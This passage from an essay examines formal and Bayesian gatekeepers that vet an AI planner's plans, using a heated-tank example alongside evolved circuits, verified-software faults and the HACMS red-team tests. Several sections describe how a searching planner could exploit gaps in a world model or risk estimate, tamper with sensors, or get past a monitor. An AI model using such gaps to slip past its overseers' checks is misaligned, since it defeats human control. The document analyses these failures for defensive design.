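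He is right that the problem moves, but the new problem is easier in one respect. Someone who assesses plans directly must judge each new plan the planner produces, including plans selected because they look safe. A sound model requires one argument about the process, which covers every plan. Engineers must still ask what could go wrong in order to decide what the model allows.

A participant in the online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues gives a reason to expect that conservative models will be too cautious to be useful. If a model must check programs for unknown security holes but cannot tell safe code from unsafe code, a conservative gatekeeper has to refuse all code. Conservatism therefore helps little, and the main difficulty is still predicting well. A defender replies that narrow specifications require far less modelling. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand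 an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without modelling the people who use it.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that the weights of large neural networks cannot be formally verified, and the literature largely agrees. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) reports that the worst-case cost of exact methods grows exponentially with network size. Looser methods scale better, but *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes that their bounds become highly conservative as networks grow, which limits them to controllers with hundreds of neurons.

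Ammann replies that a gatekeeper needs to verify only the consequences of the planner's output, not the planner's weights. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* uses a similar separation. A network with millions of neurons proposes a robot's motion, and a small, verified controller keeps the robot close to that motion. The safety certificate covers a continuous range of starting states, even though the large network is unverified.

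*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) shows the scale at which researchers now compute sound bounds for a neural controller. The controller, a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons and about 1,400 parameters, flies a standard model of a drone with six state variables. Starting from a box of initial states, the method encloses every state the drone could reach over ten steps, or one second of flight. The enclosure is sound for the drone's equations, but this does not establish that the equations allow everything a real drone does in a gust of wind.

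Experiments on hardware tend to offer weaker guarantees. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026), small networks controlled a physical drone and pole-balancing cart, making 50 or 100 decisions a second. The verification was statistical, so it bounds how often the controllers fail under sampled conditions but does not rule out failure in the worst case.

Hatfield-Dodds's objection goes too far as a universal claim, because useful sound bounds exist for small systems with known equations. But none of these systems comes close to a power grid or a supply chain. He suspects advocates of exploiting this gap by pointing to closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, and to powerful AI in general when they argue that guarantees are important. Ammann answers that a general workflow could produce many narrow guarantees, which together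 would protect much critical infrastructure. Hatfield-Dodds says he would love to see a demonstration project. The programme that Dalrymple founded aims to provide one in at least one narrow domain, with better performance and robustness than existing operations.

### Screening DNA sequences

The hardest test of the idea so far is a proposal to screen DNA orders. Synthesis machines make DNA to order, and some sequences could help someone produce a dangerous pathogen. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI system that approves a sequence only after verifying that the risk of harmful applications is below a conservative bound.

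Dickson argues that this is out of reach because predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. Hatfield-Dodds compares it to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists do not yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body is.

Ammann replies that a verifier can show that a virus cannot infect people without predicting how ill it would make them. A virus has to get into human cells first, so the verifier could check whether any protein that the sequence encodes can interact with the proteins on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. This check involves only pairs of molecules and a tiny patch of cell membrane. If no pair can interact in this way, the virus cannot infect a human. Because the rule errs on the safe side, it would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

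The logic of this reply is sound. We can rule out a harm by ruling out one thing it requires, which can take far less knowledge than predicting the harm itself. Ammann admits that the checks are too hard for current capabilities. Each check would also need a proven bound on how the molecules behave, because a prediction that is merely accurate would still contain errors that a search could find.

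But the rule does not cover all the harms that Dalrymple and colleagues want to prevent. Their specification also rejects sequences that could be used to make toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health. Toxins can harm people without a virus, and diseases of crops or livestock can harm people without infecting them. Cell entry therefore supports the claim that a given virus will not infect humans, but not the broader claim that a given sequence is harmless. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* calls this the world-spec gap, where a program does exactly what its specification requires but the specification is wrong. No amount of search would get an infectious virus past a sound version of the rule, but other kinds of harmful sequence could pass.

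The designers could add a rule for each additional kind of harm, but each rule would reject more useful sequences, and nobody has a complete list of the harms. Ammann's own plan instead loosens the restriction to recover useful products, since many medicines also bind to human cells. It would allow a flagged sequence if researchers had found an antibody that neutralizes the protein, and refuse the rest. Safety would then depend on hospitals producing the right antibody in time and on surveillance detecting the threat early. A sound model would have to allow for everything that can go wrong in a public-health response, which is much harder to bound than the behaviour of two proteins.

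## Bounds on harm from many candidate models

If nobody can prove that a useful model errs only on the safe side, engineers can keep many candidate models and judge each plan by a cautious one among them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out what such a rule can guarantee. Bengio also co-wrote the position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. In the Bayesian oracle paper, the candidates together form the world model, and the verifier bounds the probability of harm.

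The paper gives the example of a committee of equally wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. A majority vote on whether a plan is dangerous can be wrong because the correct member may be outvoted. If the committee adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, it never underestimates the danger.

Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the method weights them by the evidence. A theory τ gives a probability for everything the system may observe and, for each plan, a probability of harm. Engineers start with a prior weight P(τ) for each theory. After they see data *D*, Bayes' rule gives the posterior weight

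P(τ | *D*) ∝ P(τ) × P_τ(*D*),

where P_τ(*D*) is the probability that the theory assigned to the data, and the weights are rescaled to sum to 1.

### Three theories of the tank

Suppose the engineers consider three theories of the tank's heat input. In each theory, the warming in each minute of steam varies at random around an average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 degrees, and the theories differ only in that average. The engineers then watch five minutes of steam with the drain open, during which the liquid warms by 2 degrees a minute on average. The last two columns give the probability that four minutes of steam take the liquid from 40 degrees to 50.

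| Theory | Warming per minute, drain open / shut | Prior weight | Posterior weight | Overheats, drain open | Overheats, drain shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even heating | 2 / 2 | 98% | 99% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Stagnant liquid | 2 / 3 | 1% | 1% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Hot coil | 3 / 3 | 1% | 2 in a billion | 99.4% | 99.4% |

The data almost rule out the hot-coil theory but can't distinguish between the other two, which make the same predictions as long as the drain is open.

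Suppose the gatekeeper refuses any schedule with more than a 2 per cent risk. If it averages the theories by weight, it calculates a 1.6 per cent risk for the burst with the drain shut and admits that schedule. But if the stagnant-liquid theory is true, the schedule almost certainly overheats the tank. A good cautious rule would refuse it but admit the same burst with the drain open.

### Independent data

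In the simpler of the two settings that Bengio and colleagues study, observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The rule picks the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. After some finite number of observations, this theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one, for every plan. This is because, with enough data, the true theory has more posterior weight than any other, so a rival can have a larger product only by predicting more harm.

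For the burst with the drain shut, the product is 0.006 for even heating and 0.010 for stagnant liquid. The rule therefore uses the stagnant-liquid theory and rejects the schedule.

The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, and it assumes that no two theories predict the same data. Records in which the drain is always open violate that assumption. If the engineers had given the stagnant-liquid theory a prior weight of 0.5 per cent, the rule would have picked even heating and allowed the burst, and more records with the drain open would not have helped. But data with the drain shut would help quickly. Two typical minutes of steam would turn odds of 98 to 1 against the stagnant-liquid theory into about 5 to 1 in its favour.

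### Data that depend on earlier plans

Independence fails once a planner chooses schedules based on earlier results. The true theory may then never gain the most weight, but with probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior weight never falls below δ*p*, where *p* is its prior weight.

To see why, let *w* be the true theory's current weight. Each observation *z* multiplies 1/*w* by P_mix(*z*)/P_true(*z*), where P_mix is the weighted average of all the theories' predictions. Since the true theory generates the observations, the average of this factor is

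Σ P_true(*z*) × P_mix(*z*)/P_true(*z*) = Σ P_mix(*z*) ≤ 1,

where the sums run over the observations that the true theory allows. So 1/*w* does not grow on average. A positive quantity that does not grow on average has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, by the same principle that gave the 1/λ bound of Žikelić and colleagues.

The gatekeeper therefore keeps every theory whose weight is at least a share *c* of the combined weight of itself and all weightier theories. If *c* is less than δ*p*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all plans *x*,

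P(harm | *x*, true theory, *D*) ≤ the largest P(harm | *x*, τ, *D*) among the theories τ that the gatekeeper keeps.

Suppose the tank's engineers want δ to be 5 per cent and believe that the true theory has a prior weight of at least 1 per cent. They need a *c* below 0.0005, so they keep the theories of even heating and stagnant liquid and drop the hot-coil theory. The highest remaining estimate of harm is 99.4 per cent with the drain shut and 0.6 per cent with it open, so the gatekeeper allows the burst only with the drain open.

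Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a toy problem with posteriors that can be computed exactly. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten slot machines whose average payoffs depend on a hidden string of ten bits, and the game ends in an explosion if a payoff exceeds a threshold. With *c* close to 0, the second rule blocked almost every move, so there were few explosions and little reward. With *c* close to 1, it rarely blocked a move and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a simple average over the theories, sometimes better on both reward and explosions and sometimes worse on both. Because all 1,024 strings had the same prior weight, the theorem gives no guarantee for *c* above about 0.001.

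The experiment also shows how a tolerated risk adds up. If every move carries a 10 per cent chance of explosion, the chance over a game of 25 moves is 93 per cent. A search for throughput pushes schedules towards the risk limit, so a limit of 2 per cent per shift could mean a 64 per cent chance of overheating within 50 shifts.

### Plans on which every candidate is wrong

The bound covers all plans at once, so it does not weaken as the planner compares more of them. The argument about 1/*w* also holds whichever schedule the planner chose, provided the theories predict only the results of schedules, not the planner's choices. Even a planner that knew the true theory and wanted the gatekeeper to drop it would have at most a 5 per cent chance of success. But if it succeeded, it could exploit the failure on every later shift.

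The same rule gives some protection against tampering. One theory may define harm as the tank overheating, and another as the thermometer recording that it overheated. They agree as long as the thermometer works, so data cannot separate them, and a gatekeeper with a small enough *c* very probably keeps both. If the first theory also counts disturbing the thermometer as harm, the gatekeeper blocks schedules that would disturb it.

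These bounds depend on realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the models under consideration. Suppose all three theories are false because the reaction in the tank gives off heat above 45 degrees, adding 1.5 degrees by the end of the burst. Four minutes of steam with the drain open then have a 27 per cent chance of overheating the tank. But both remaining theories predict a risk of 0.6 per cent, so the gatekeeper admits the schedule.

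Taking the worst candidate blocks plans on which the candidates disagree, but not plans on which all of them are wrong in the same direction. A search for throughput leads to the second kind here, because hot liquid yields more product. This may be why Tian and colleagues' penalty on disagreement among predictors helped less on Wall than correcting the training data did, since predictors that learn from the same faulty recordings tend to share the fault.

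Without realizability, the weights can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories with opposite biases, such as a 70 and a 30 per cent chance of heads. Eventually there will be nine more tails than heads, which makes the odds against the 70 per cent theory about 2,000 to 1. With a *c* of 0.001, the gatekeeper drops it. If heads are harmful, the risk under the remaining theory is 30 per cent, when it is really 50. A long run of heads later reverses the weights, and they continue to switch back and forth indefinitely.

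### The price of including more theories

Engineers can make realizability more plausible by adding theories. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, suggest using the set of all world models that are computable in a weak sense, which they consider large enough to make the assumption innocuous.

But such a large set leads to extreme caution. In a common scheme, a theory that takes *k* bits to write down has a prior weight of about 2⁻ᵏ. If the true theory takes 100 bits, *c* must be below δ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Another theory might match the true one except for predicting that one untried schedule overheats the tank. If that exception takes 20 more bits, this theory has about a millionth of the true theory's weight, and the ratio stays the same until someone runs the schedule. Once the data favour the true theory, a millionth of its weight is far above *c*.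 The gatekeeper therefore rejects the schedule, along with every other untried one that is about as easy to describe. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of overcaution as an open problem.

Cohen and Hutter accept the caution and add a mentor, which is a person or a policy already known to be safe. Their agent considers just enough of its most probable world models to cover a fixed share of the posterior, such as 95 per cent, and maximizes its expected reward in the worst of them. With suitable settings, a given kind of unprecedented event very probably never happens unless the mentor causes it first.

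*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) reaches a similar result without taking the worst case over models. The agent's prior allows for a terrible reward that the real environment never gives. After a long period of high rewards, the agent has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new, and the mentor takes over when the agent's predicted value falls too low. Both results still assume that the true environment is among the models. For the tank, such an agent would leave it to the operators to discover new kinds of schedule.

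A smaller class of physics-based theories would let more new schedules through, but the engineers would then need a reason to believe that the class contains the true theory.

### Sets of probabilities

Engineers can also require less of each candidate model. In the theorem above, a theory is one exact probability distribution, so it has to be right about everything it predicts. Several other approaches use a set of distributions without weights and rely on the worst case in the set. Imprecise probability gives each event the lowest and highest probabilities that the set allows. In economics, max-min expected utility ranks choices by their lowest expected value under any of several priors. In a robust Markov decision process, the transition probabilities between states can lie anywhere within given ranges, and the planner maximizes its worst-case return.

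Suppose the chance that a pressure surge overheats the tank is between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent in each minute of steam. The robust calculation uses 0.3 per cent for every minute, so ten minutes of steam carry a risk of at most 1 − 0.997¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. This bound holds even if the true chance drifts within the range, so that no theory with a fixed chance describes it. As with a sound over-approximation, the set only has to contain the truth.

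Someone still has to justify which models the set includes. Cohen and Hutter object that robust methods of this kind assume roughly known probabilities for every transition, and that learning them would require observing the failures the policy should avoid. If the models are not weighted, a single absurd one can also rule out every plan.

In infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. A planner judges a plan under each hypothesis by the distribution in the set that is worst for that plan, and it can shift weight between hypotheses as evidence comes in. The hypothesis that steam warms the liquid by 2 to 3.2 degrees a minute can then be true without describing anything else about the tank. This weakens the realizability assumption but does not remove it, because a planner can still exploit a hypothesis whose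 range is too narrow.

### Posteriors estimated by neural networks

Nobody can calculate exact posterior weights for a rich set of theories, so Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate them. Bengio argues in a plain-language account, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, that such estimates can converge on the true posterior with more computing power, without more data. But an imperfect network adds its own errors, and in the 2024 paper Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the planner has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

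The search for a cautious theory is another weak point, because if it misses the theory that predicts harm, the gatekeeper admits a dangerous plan. A proof search that misses a proof only leads the gatekeeper to refuse a safe plan. *AI and World Models* (2026) suggests that ordinary software could check Bayesian inferences proposed by neural networks, as it checks proofs. Software can confirm the weight and predicted harm of a theory the network has found, but it is much harder to confirm that the network hasn't missed a plausible theory that predicts more harm.

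Bengio has since developed the idea as Scientist AI, a system that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed it, and the non-profit LawZero is developing it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal safety argument. A trained predictor estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language, and a guardrail withholds an output if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much.

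The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by *C* × *R*. Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with a similar training loss, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. The argument that both are small is that training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, and that the harms in question require many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a predictor must wrongly clear 100 messages to each of 100 users to cause harm. If 1 per cent of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence.

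This calculation changes when a planner chooses the schedule, because the planner can search for one on which the estimate is wrong, and a single wrong estimate can let a tank overheat. If each predictor still has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly clearing each dangerous schedule, independently of the others, more than 99.9 per cent of predictors would wrongly clear at least one of 1,000 such schedules.

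The safety argument is not meant to cover this case. The paper sets aside adversarial queries, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, also excludes "one-off honest mistakes". The guarantee is also relative to the posterior, so even a perfect predictor can miss a hazard that the data do not reveal.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also accept that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may be overconfident on rare queries. They mean rare among the queries the deployed system receives, and a planner that searches hard helps determine which queries those are. They propose a safety margin based on the predictor's error, so that an estimated risk must fall well below the limit. But this margin holds only with high probability over queries, so, like an error rate measured on ordinary schedules, it may fail for the one schedule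 a planner picks out of a million.

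## Causal channels the model leaves out

Adding candidate theories protects the tank only if at least one of them includes the effect that would overheat it. People write theories about effects they have thought of, so every theory in a large set can have the same gap. An omitted channel is one such gap, a way for a plan to affect the world that the model does not represent. The third condition in the definition by Dalrymple and colleagues excludes these gaps by requiring a model of every future effect that matters to the specification. But the definition includes no test for whether engineers have met this condition.

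### Missing routes and wrong numbers

Suppose the heated tank and a neighbouring vessel empty into the same drainpipe. The neighbour runs at 90 degrees, and whenever both drains are open, some of its liquid backs up the pipe and warms the tank by half a degree a minute. The engineers' world model covers the tank, its valves and its heating rates, including the faster heating when the drain is shut. It omits the neighbouring vessel, so in the model only steam can warm the tank.

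In one part of a planner's schedule, the liquid starts at 46 degrees, and the steam valve and cold feed stay closed for ten minutes while product drains off. The real liquid reaches 51 degrees. The table shows the gatekeeper's decision on these ten minutes under four models.

| What can warm the liquid in the model | Highest temperature in the model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, by up to 2.2 degrees a minute | 46 | Admit |
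| Steam, by up to 3.2 degrees a minute | 46 | Admit |
| Steam, by up to 10 degrees a minute | 46 | Admit |
| Steam, by up to 2.2 degrees a minute, and anything else, by up to 0.6 | 52 | Refuse |

A wrong parameter can be fixed by changing the model's numbers. When the engineers set the heating rate too low for a shut drain, raising it fixed the model. But no heating rate for steam can make up for the pipe the model leaves out, because the liquid warms while the steam is off. Engineers who respond to doubt by widening every range in the model can therefore make it very cautious about steam and still certify the schedule that overheats the tank.

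The earlier repair makes this schedule more likely. The model now allows for faster heating with the drain shut, so the gatekeeper accepts long bursts of steam only while the drain is open. The most productive certified schedules therefore keep the drain open, which is when heat can come up the pipe. The planner can find these schedules without any information about the neighbouring vessel.

### When an omission does no harm

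In the last row of the table, the gatekeeper makes the right decision although nobody has put the pipe into the model. Soundness concerns only what can happen next, whatever the cause. Let *h* stand for everything the model omits, such as the contents of the neighbouring vessel. The real next states then depend on the modelled state *x*, the action *u* and also on *h*, and the model is sound if

F(*x*, *h*, *u*) ⊆ G(*x*, *u*) for every *x*, every *u* and every value of *h* that can occur.

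This condition holds if the omitted effect changes only modelled variables, and by no more than the model allows. The pipe adds 0.5 degrees a minute, within the 0.6 that the last model allows for unexplained causes.

Under a fixed schedule, an allowance of this kind adds up to 288 degrees over a 480-minute shift. Feedback stops it from accumulating. Suppose the planner submits a rule that opens the steam valve for a minute when the thermometer reads below 46.9 degrees, and otherwise opens the cold feed, which cools the liquid by 1.8 degrees a minute. The thermometer is accurate to within 0.2 degrees of the hottest liquid, so a minute of steam takes the liquid to at most 46.9 + 0.2 + 2.2 + 0.6 = 49.9 degrees. A minute of cold feed lowers the temperature by at least 1.2 degrees. The tank stays below 50 degrees for the whole shift, and the steam threshold is only 0.6 degrees lower than it would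 be if steam were the only source of heat.

But the hidden effect may also make the temperature uneven across the tank. If the hot liquid enters at the bottom of the tank and the thermometer hangs near the top, the hottest liquid may be a full degree warmer than the reading. The rule then fails, even though the tank as a whole warms no faster than the model allows.

Effects can also build up unobserved. Suppose hot liquid collects in the pipe while the tank's drain is shut, then flows into the tank all at once when the drain opens. An engineer who watched the tank with its drain open would measure warming of half a degree a minute. A schedule that shuts the drain for ten minutes and then opens it could warm the tank by 5 degrees in one minute. Hidden quantities like this are the hardest to cover with a fixed allowance, because their effect at any moment depends on what the plan did earlier.

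If the engineers set the 0.6 allowance to the largest unexplained change in a year of records, it covers only the schedules that operators ran. The planner can submit others, just as it could submit schedules to which an error rate from ordinary shifts did not apply. The allowance has to be justified for every schedule, which is hard to do when nobody has identified the cause of the change.

### Searches that used unplanned routes

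Experiments with evolved electronics give the clearest evidence that a search can find such routes without any knowledge of them. Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes a circuit that artificial evolution designed on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells software can reconnect. With 100 cells and no clock, the circuit had to hold its output at one voltage for a 1 kHz tone and at another for a 10 kHz tone. Each cell passes a signal on in a few nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times faster than the waves the circuit had to tell apart, and many people thought the task impossible.

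A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit. The algorithm started with 50 random strings, loaded each one into the real chip, and scored it on five seconds of tones. It then bred the next generation from the better circuits, with some random changes. After about 4,100 generations, or roughly 200,000 tests, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

Thompson then looked for the parts of the circuit that mattered. He traced every path through wires and cells to the output, and only about half of the cells and wires were on such a path. Next he held cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that did no harm. Some cells had no path to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit work worse. They probably affected their immediate neighbours by some means other than the wiring.

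In the usual digital model of such a chip, a verifier could easily prove that an unconnected cell has no effect on the output. The proof would be valid, but its conclusion would be false for Thompson's chip. Testing for omitted effects one at a time can also miss them. When Thompson searched for the cells that mattered, he found that in one corner of the circuit, holding any single cell constant did too little harm for his automatic tests to detect, but holding all of them constant did noticeable harm.

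*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a later experiment in which Layzell tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, from ten transistors and no capacitors. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, but some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They picked up radio signals from computers in the laboratory, with the tracks of the printed circuit board serving as an aerial, and amplified them. The signals were steady enough over the two milliseconds of measurement to earn a good score.

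Layzell had unintentionally rewarded this. Oscillation almost never arises by chance in a network of transistors, so he also gave credit for a strong output signal, even if it was noise. Other circuits depended on equipment in the room. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, because it gave them a path to zero volts. Some stopped oscillating when a soldering iron on a nearby workbench was disconnected from the mains. The experimenters could restart one of these by reloading it, with the iron on or off, but only if they set its switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspect that it depended on a stored electric charge, which would be a hidden quantity affected by the circuit's earlier settings.

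Once the researchers knew about the oscilloscope, they could simulate it as a simple resistance, and the simulated circuit worked. They had less success with the oscillators. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit did not oscillate. Known channels are therefore often easy to model, but even a careful list of expected channels can be incomplete.

Both experiments scored every candidate on what it did in the real world, and a planner that learns from production records is scored the same way. If a planner scores its schedules only in the world model, heat from the shared pipe cannot improve a schedule's score. Bird and Layzell make this point about simulations in general, arguing that evolution inside a simulation cannot produce a truly new sensor because the designer decides beforehand which parts of the environment can affect the circuit. They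 regard this as a drawback for robotics, but it is an advantage for a gatekeeper. The advantage is incomplete because the tank's planner can still happen to choose a schedule that the pipe's heat affects.

The evolved circuits also had unusual freedom, because the researchers deliberately dropped the design rules that engineers use to make circuits predictable, such as a common clock. The results were fragile. Replacing transistors in a working oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30 per cent. A planner that can only set three valves once a minute has far fewer ways to interact with its surroundings than one that can send arbitrary signals to the valve motors.

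### Where software proofs stopped applying

Verified software is a harder test of the critics' argument, because a computer follows its formal description much more closely than a chemical tank does. If omitted causal channels matter even in verified software, they should matter more elsewhere.

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and its developers proved that the translation preserves the program's meaning. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with randomly generated programs for three years and reported more than 325 new bugs, including some in CompCert. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, explain that CompCert's bugs were in the front end, which the proof did not cover at the time, and in the proof's model of the hardware. The testers found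 none in the middle of the compiler, where every other compiler they tested had bugs. According to a passage quoted in the blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), the version of CompCert under development in early 2011 was the only compiler in which the testers could not find wrongly translated code, after about six years of processor time.

Distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data, are more exposed, because they depend on networks and disks. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent over eight months looking for faults in three verified ones and found 16. The faults fell into three groups:

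- Eleven were in the shim layer, the unproven code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk.
- Three were in the verification tools. Two of these could cause the tools to accept incorrect programs.
- Two were in the specifications.

The researchers searched specifically for faults in the protocols that the proofs covered and found none. Unverified systems of the same kind, including mature ones, have many such faults.

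Chapar, one of the three systems, had an error that no change to its model's settings could have fixed, because the model left out an event. Its servers sent each other updates over a network service that sometimes delivers a packet twice. The algorithm assumed reliable delivery, so a server that received an old update again reapplied it, and a client could then read a value that a later update had already replaced. Network engineers know that packets can be duplicated, but the algorithm's description of the network did not include duplicates. In Verdi, another of the systems, a client could hide commands inside the name of a stored item, which made the server return wrong values for other items. The proof did not cover the possibility that the text of a request could affect the rest of the data.

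In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues published a security proof for the four-message exchange in which a device joining a WPA2 wireless network agrees on a fresh encryption key with the access point. Their model did not describe when the device installs the key. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device install the same key twice, which resets counters that the encryption relies on and can expose some of the traffic. The key still stayed secret and each side had still confirmed the other's identity, as He and colleagues had proved.

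RowHammer is an omitted channel inside the hardware. Yoongu Kim and colleagues reported in 2014 that a program can flip bits in one row of memory cells by rapidly and repeatedly reading the neighbouring rows. They caused such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. Proofs about software normally assume that memory changes only where a program writes to it. In 2015, researchers at Google used RowHammer to take over the core of an operating system. Like Thompson's unconnected cells, the rows affect each other because they are physically close, which a model of the chip's logic leaves out.

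All of these failures occurred where a proof relied on an assumption about something outside it. CompCert and all three distributed systems each had at least one such fault. Engineers who estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance that a new world model is unsound would need a reason to expect to do much better than these teams. The distributed systems were research prototypes, and a mature product should do better, but the gap between these results and one in a thousand is large.

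The same evidence is also somewhat encouraging. The faulty interface code that Fonseca and colleagues studied came to only a few hundred lines per system, a tiny fraction of what the proofs relied on. Their tests for it automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Engineers who know where the assumptions are can concentrate on them, whereas in an unverified system a fault may be anywhere.

### Verified systems that withstood attack

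The proponents' best evidence comes from HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA to build vehicles that hackers could not take over. Fisher and colleagues report that a "red team" of professional attackers first spent six weeks on each unmodified vehicle and found serious weaknesses in all of them. For example, they could take control of a small quadcopter in flight.

Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved, among other things, that the software ignores any message without the right credentials. The red team did not break in, despite having the full source code, the design documents and another six weeks.

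In the next, more demanding test, the quadcopter also carried an ordinary, unverified camera program, and Boeing prepared an unmanned helicopter in a similar way. The verified software and the camera program ran on the same computer under seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system. Its developers had proved that it keeps separate parts of the system from interfering with each other. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and the proof took 480,000 lines and 11 person-years. The red team had full control of the unverified part from the start, but in six weeks it could not break out of that part or disturb the flight of either vehicle. During one flight, it destroyed the camera program from inside the quadcopter, but the flight controls kept working.

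In HACMS, attackers who knew everything about the design tried to break a guarantee and failed. Critics who say that formal guarantees fail under any serious search have to explain this result. However, the attackers had no physical access to the vehicles, and the researchers assumed that the hardware was correct. An attacker who can run any program on a computer can attempt a RowHammer attack, but HACMS did not cover hardware faults. The researchers also explicitly excluded radio jamming from their proof that the quadcopter eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it, since jamming stops messages from arriving.

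A capable AI could also conduct a stronger search than human experts did in their six-week attack. The experts found no fault, but this doesn't show how much longer they would have needed to find one, or whether more time would have been enough.

Ammann cites HACMS in the 2026 version of the programme thesis, which makes cybersecurity the initial focus. The programme hopes to move from there to systems that depend on microelectronics, physical dynamics, random environments and learned components. Much of HACMS's success probably came from having only a few routes by which messages could enter the vehicle's computer. The proofs covered how the software handled messages from each one. An energy grid can be affected through many more routes.

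### Extending the proof to the hardware

One response to RowHammer and similar attacks is to include the hardware in the proof. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes "provably compliant hardware", which would be physically unable to violate its specification, such as a lock that opens only for the correct key or an AI chip that runs only programs that carry a proof of their safety. Networks of these devices would enforce "provable contracts", which check a proof or a cryptographic signature before a machine may act. For example, a drone would need a proof of safety to fly, and a laboratory machine would need one to make DNA.

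Several barriers of this kind are harder to defeat than one. In their example of a terrorist who wants to release a virus, the design software, the chips, the DNA machine and the drones would each require a proof, so an error in one device's model causes harm only if the plan also gets past the others. This helps a great deal if the devices have unrelated gaps. If they all rely on the same incomplete account of which viruses harm people, a harmful virus missing from that account will get past every device.

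Tegmark and Omohundro support their proposal with Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every situation satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. This is right for a machine that the axioms describe completely, but the argument does not protect against false axioms. The engineers' model assumes as an axiom that only steam warms the tank, and a theorem that depends on this axiom does not apply to a tank with a shared pipe. A finite list of states is also only a description of a computer, and Thompson's circuit shows that a digital chip can behave in ways its digital description leaves out.

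Tegmark and Omohundro recognize that a model can leave out causal channels. They list as an open challenge finding methods to bound the error that arises when engineers treat a physical system as a computation, and to turn this into a bound on the system's behaviour. They cite an attack in which someone adds a tiny hidden capacitor to a chip during manufacture. A rarely used instruction gradually charges the capacitor, and the charge eventually gives the attacker access. The chip could pass every logical test while the capacitor was empty. An omitted channel is most dangerous when, like this capacitor, it does not appear in the model and stores a record of what the program has done.

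Their proposed defences are controlled manufacturing, chips designed to be easier to inspect, and housings with sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. If the sensors detect tampering, the device erases its cryptographic keys. They would also like a proof that the device detects every physically possible attack. Such a proof would need a model of all those attacks, so the engineers would still have to show that the model left nothing out. But they would be doing so for a small sealed box that is the same in every plant that uses it, which seems much more manageable than making a separate argument for each factory.

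### Closing the environment

Engineers can also change the world to fit the model. If the tank's owners give it its own drainpipe, the model's assumption that nothing flows in from the neighbouring vessel becomes true.

This removes a channel that someone has noticed, but closing a system can also deal with unnoticed ones. All the heat that warms the tank must either cross its boundary or arise inside it. Its warming in any minute is therefore at most

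(heat that crosses the boundary + heat released inside) ÷ heat capacity of the liquid.

The engineers need to find the openings in the boundary and bound what can pass through each, but they do not need to know what lies beyond it. Warming a tank of 1,000 litres of water by half a degree a minute takes about 35 kilowatts. A well-insulated wall lets through far less than that, so a flow of this size needs a pipe, and an inspector can count the pipes. The engineers also have to bound the heat from any chemical reaction in the liquid, which an inspection of the outside would not reveal. An allowance derived from these bounds holds for every schedule, including those that no operator has run.

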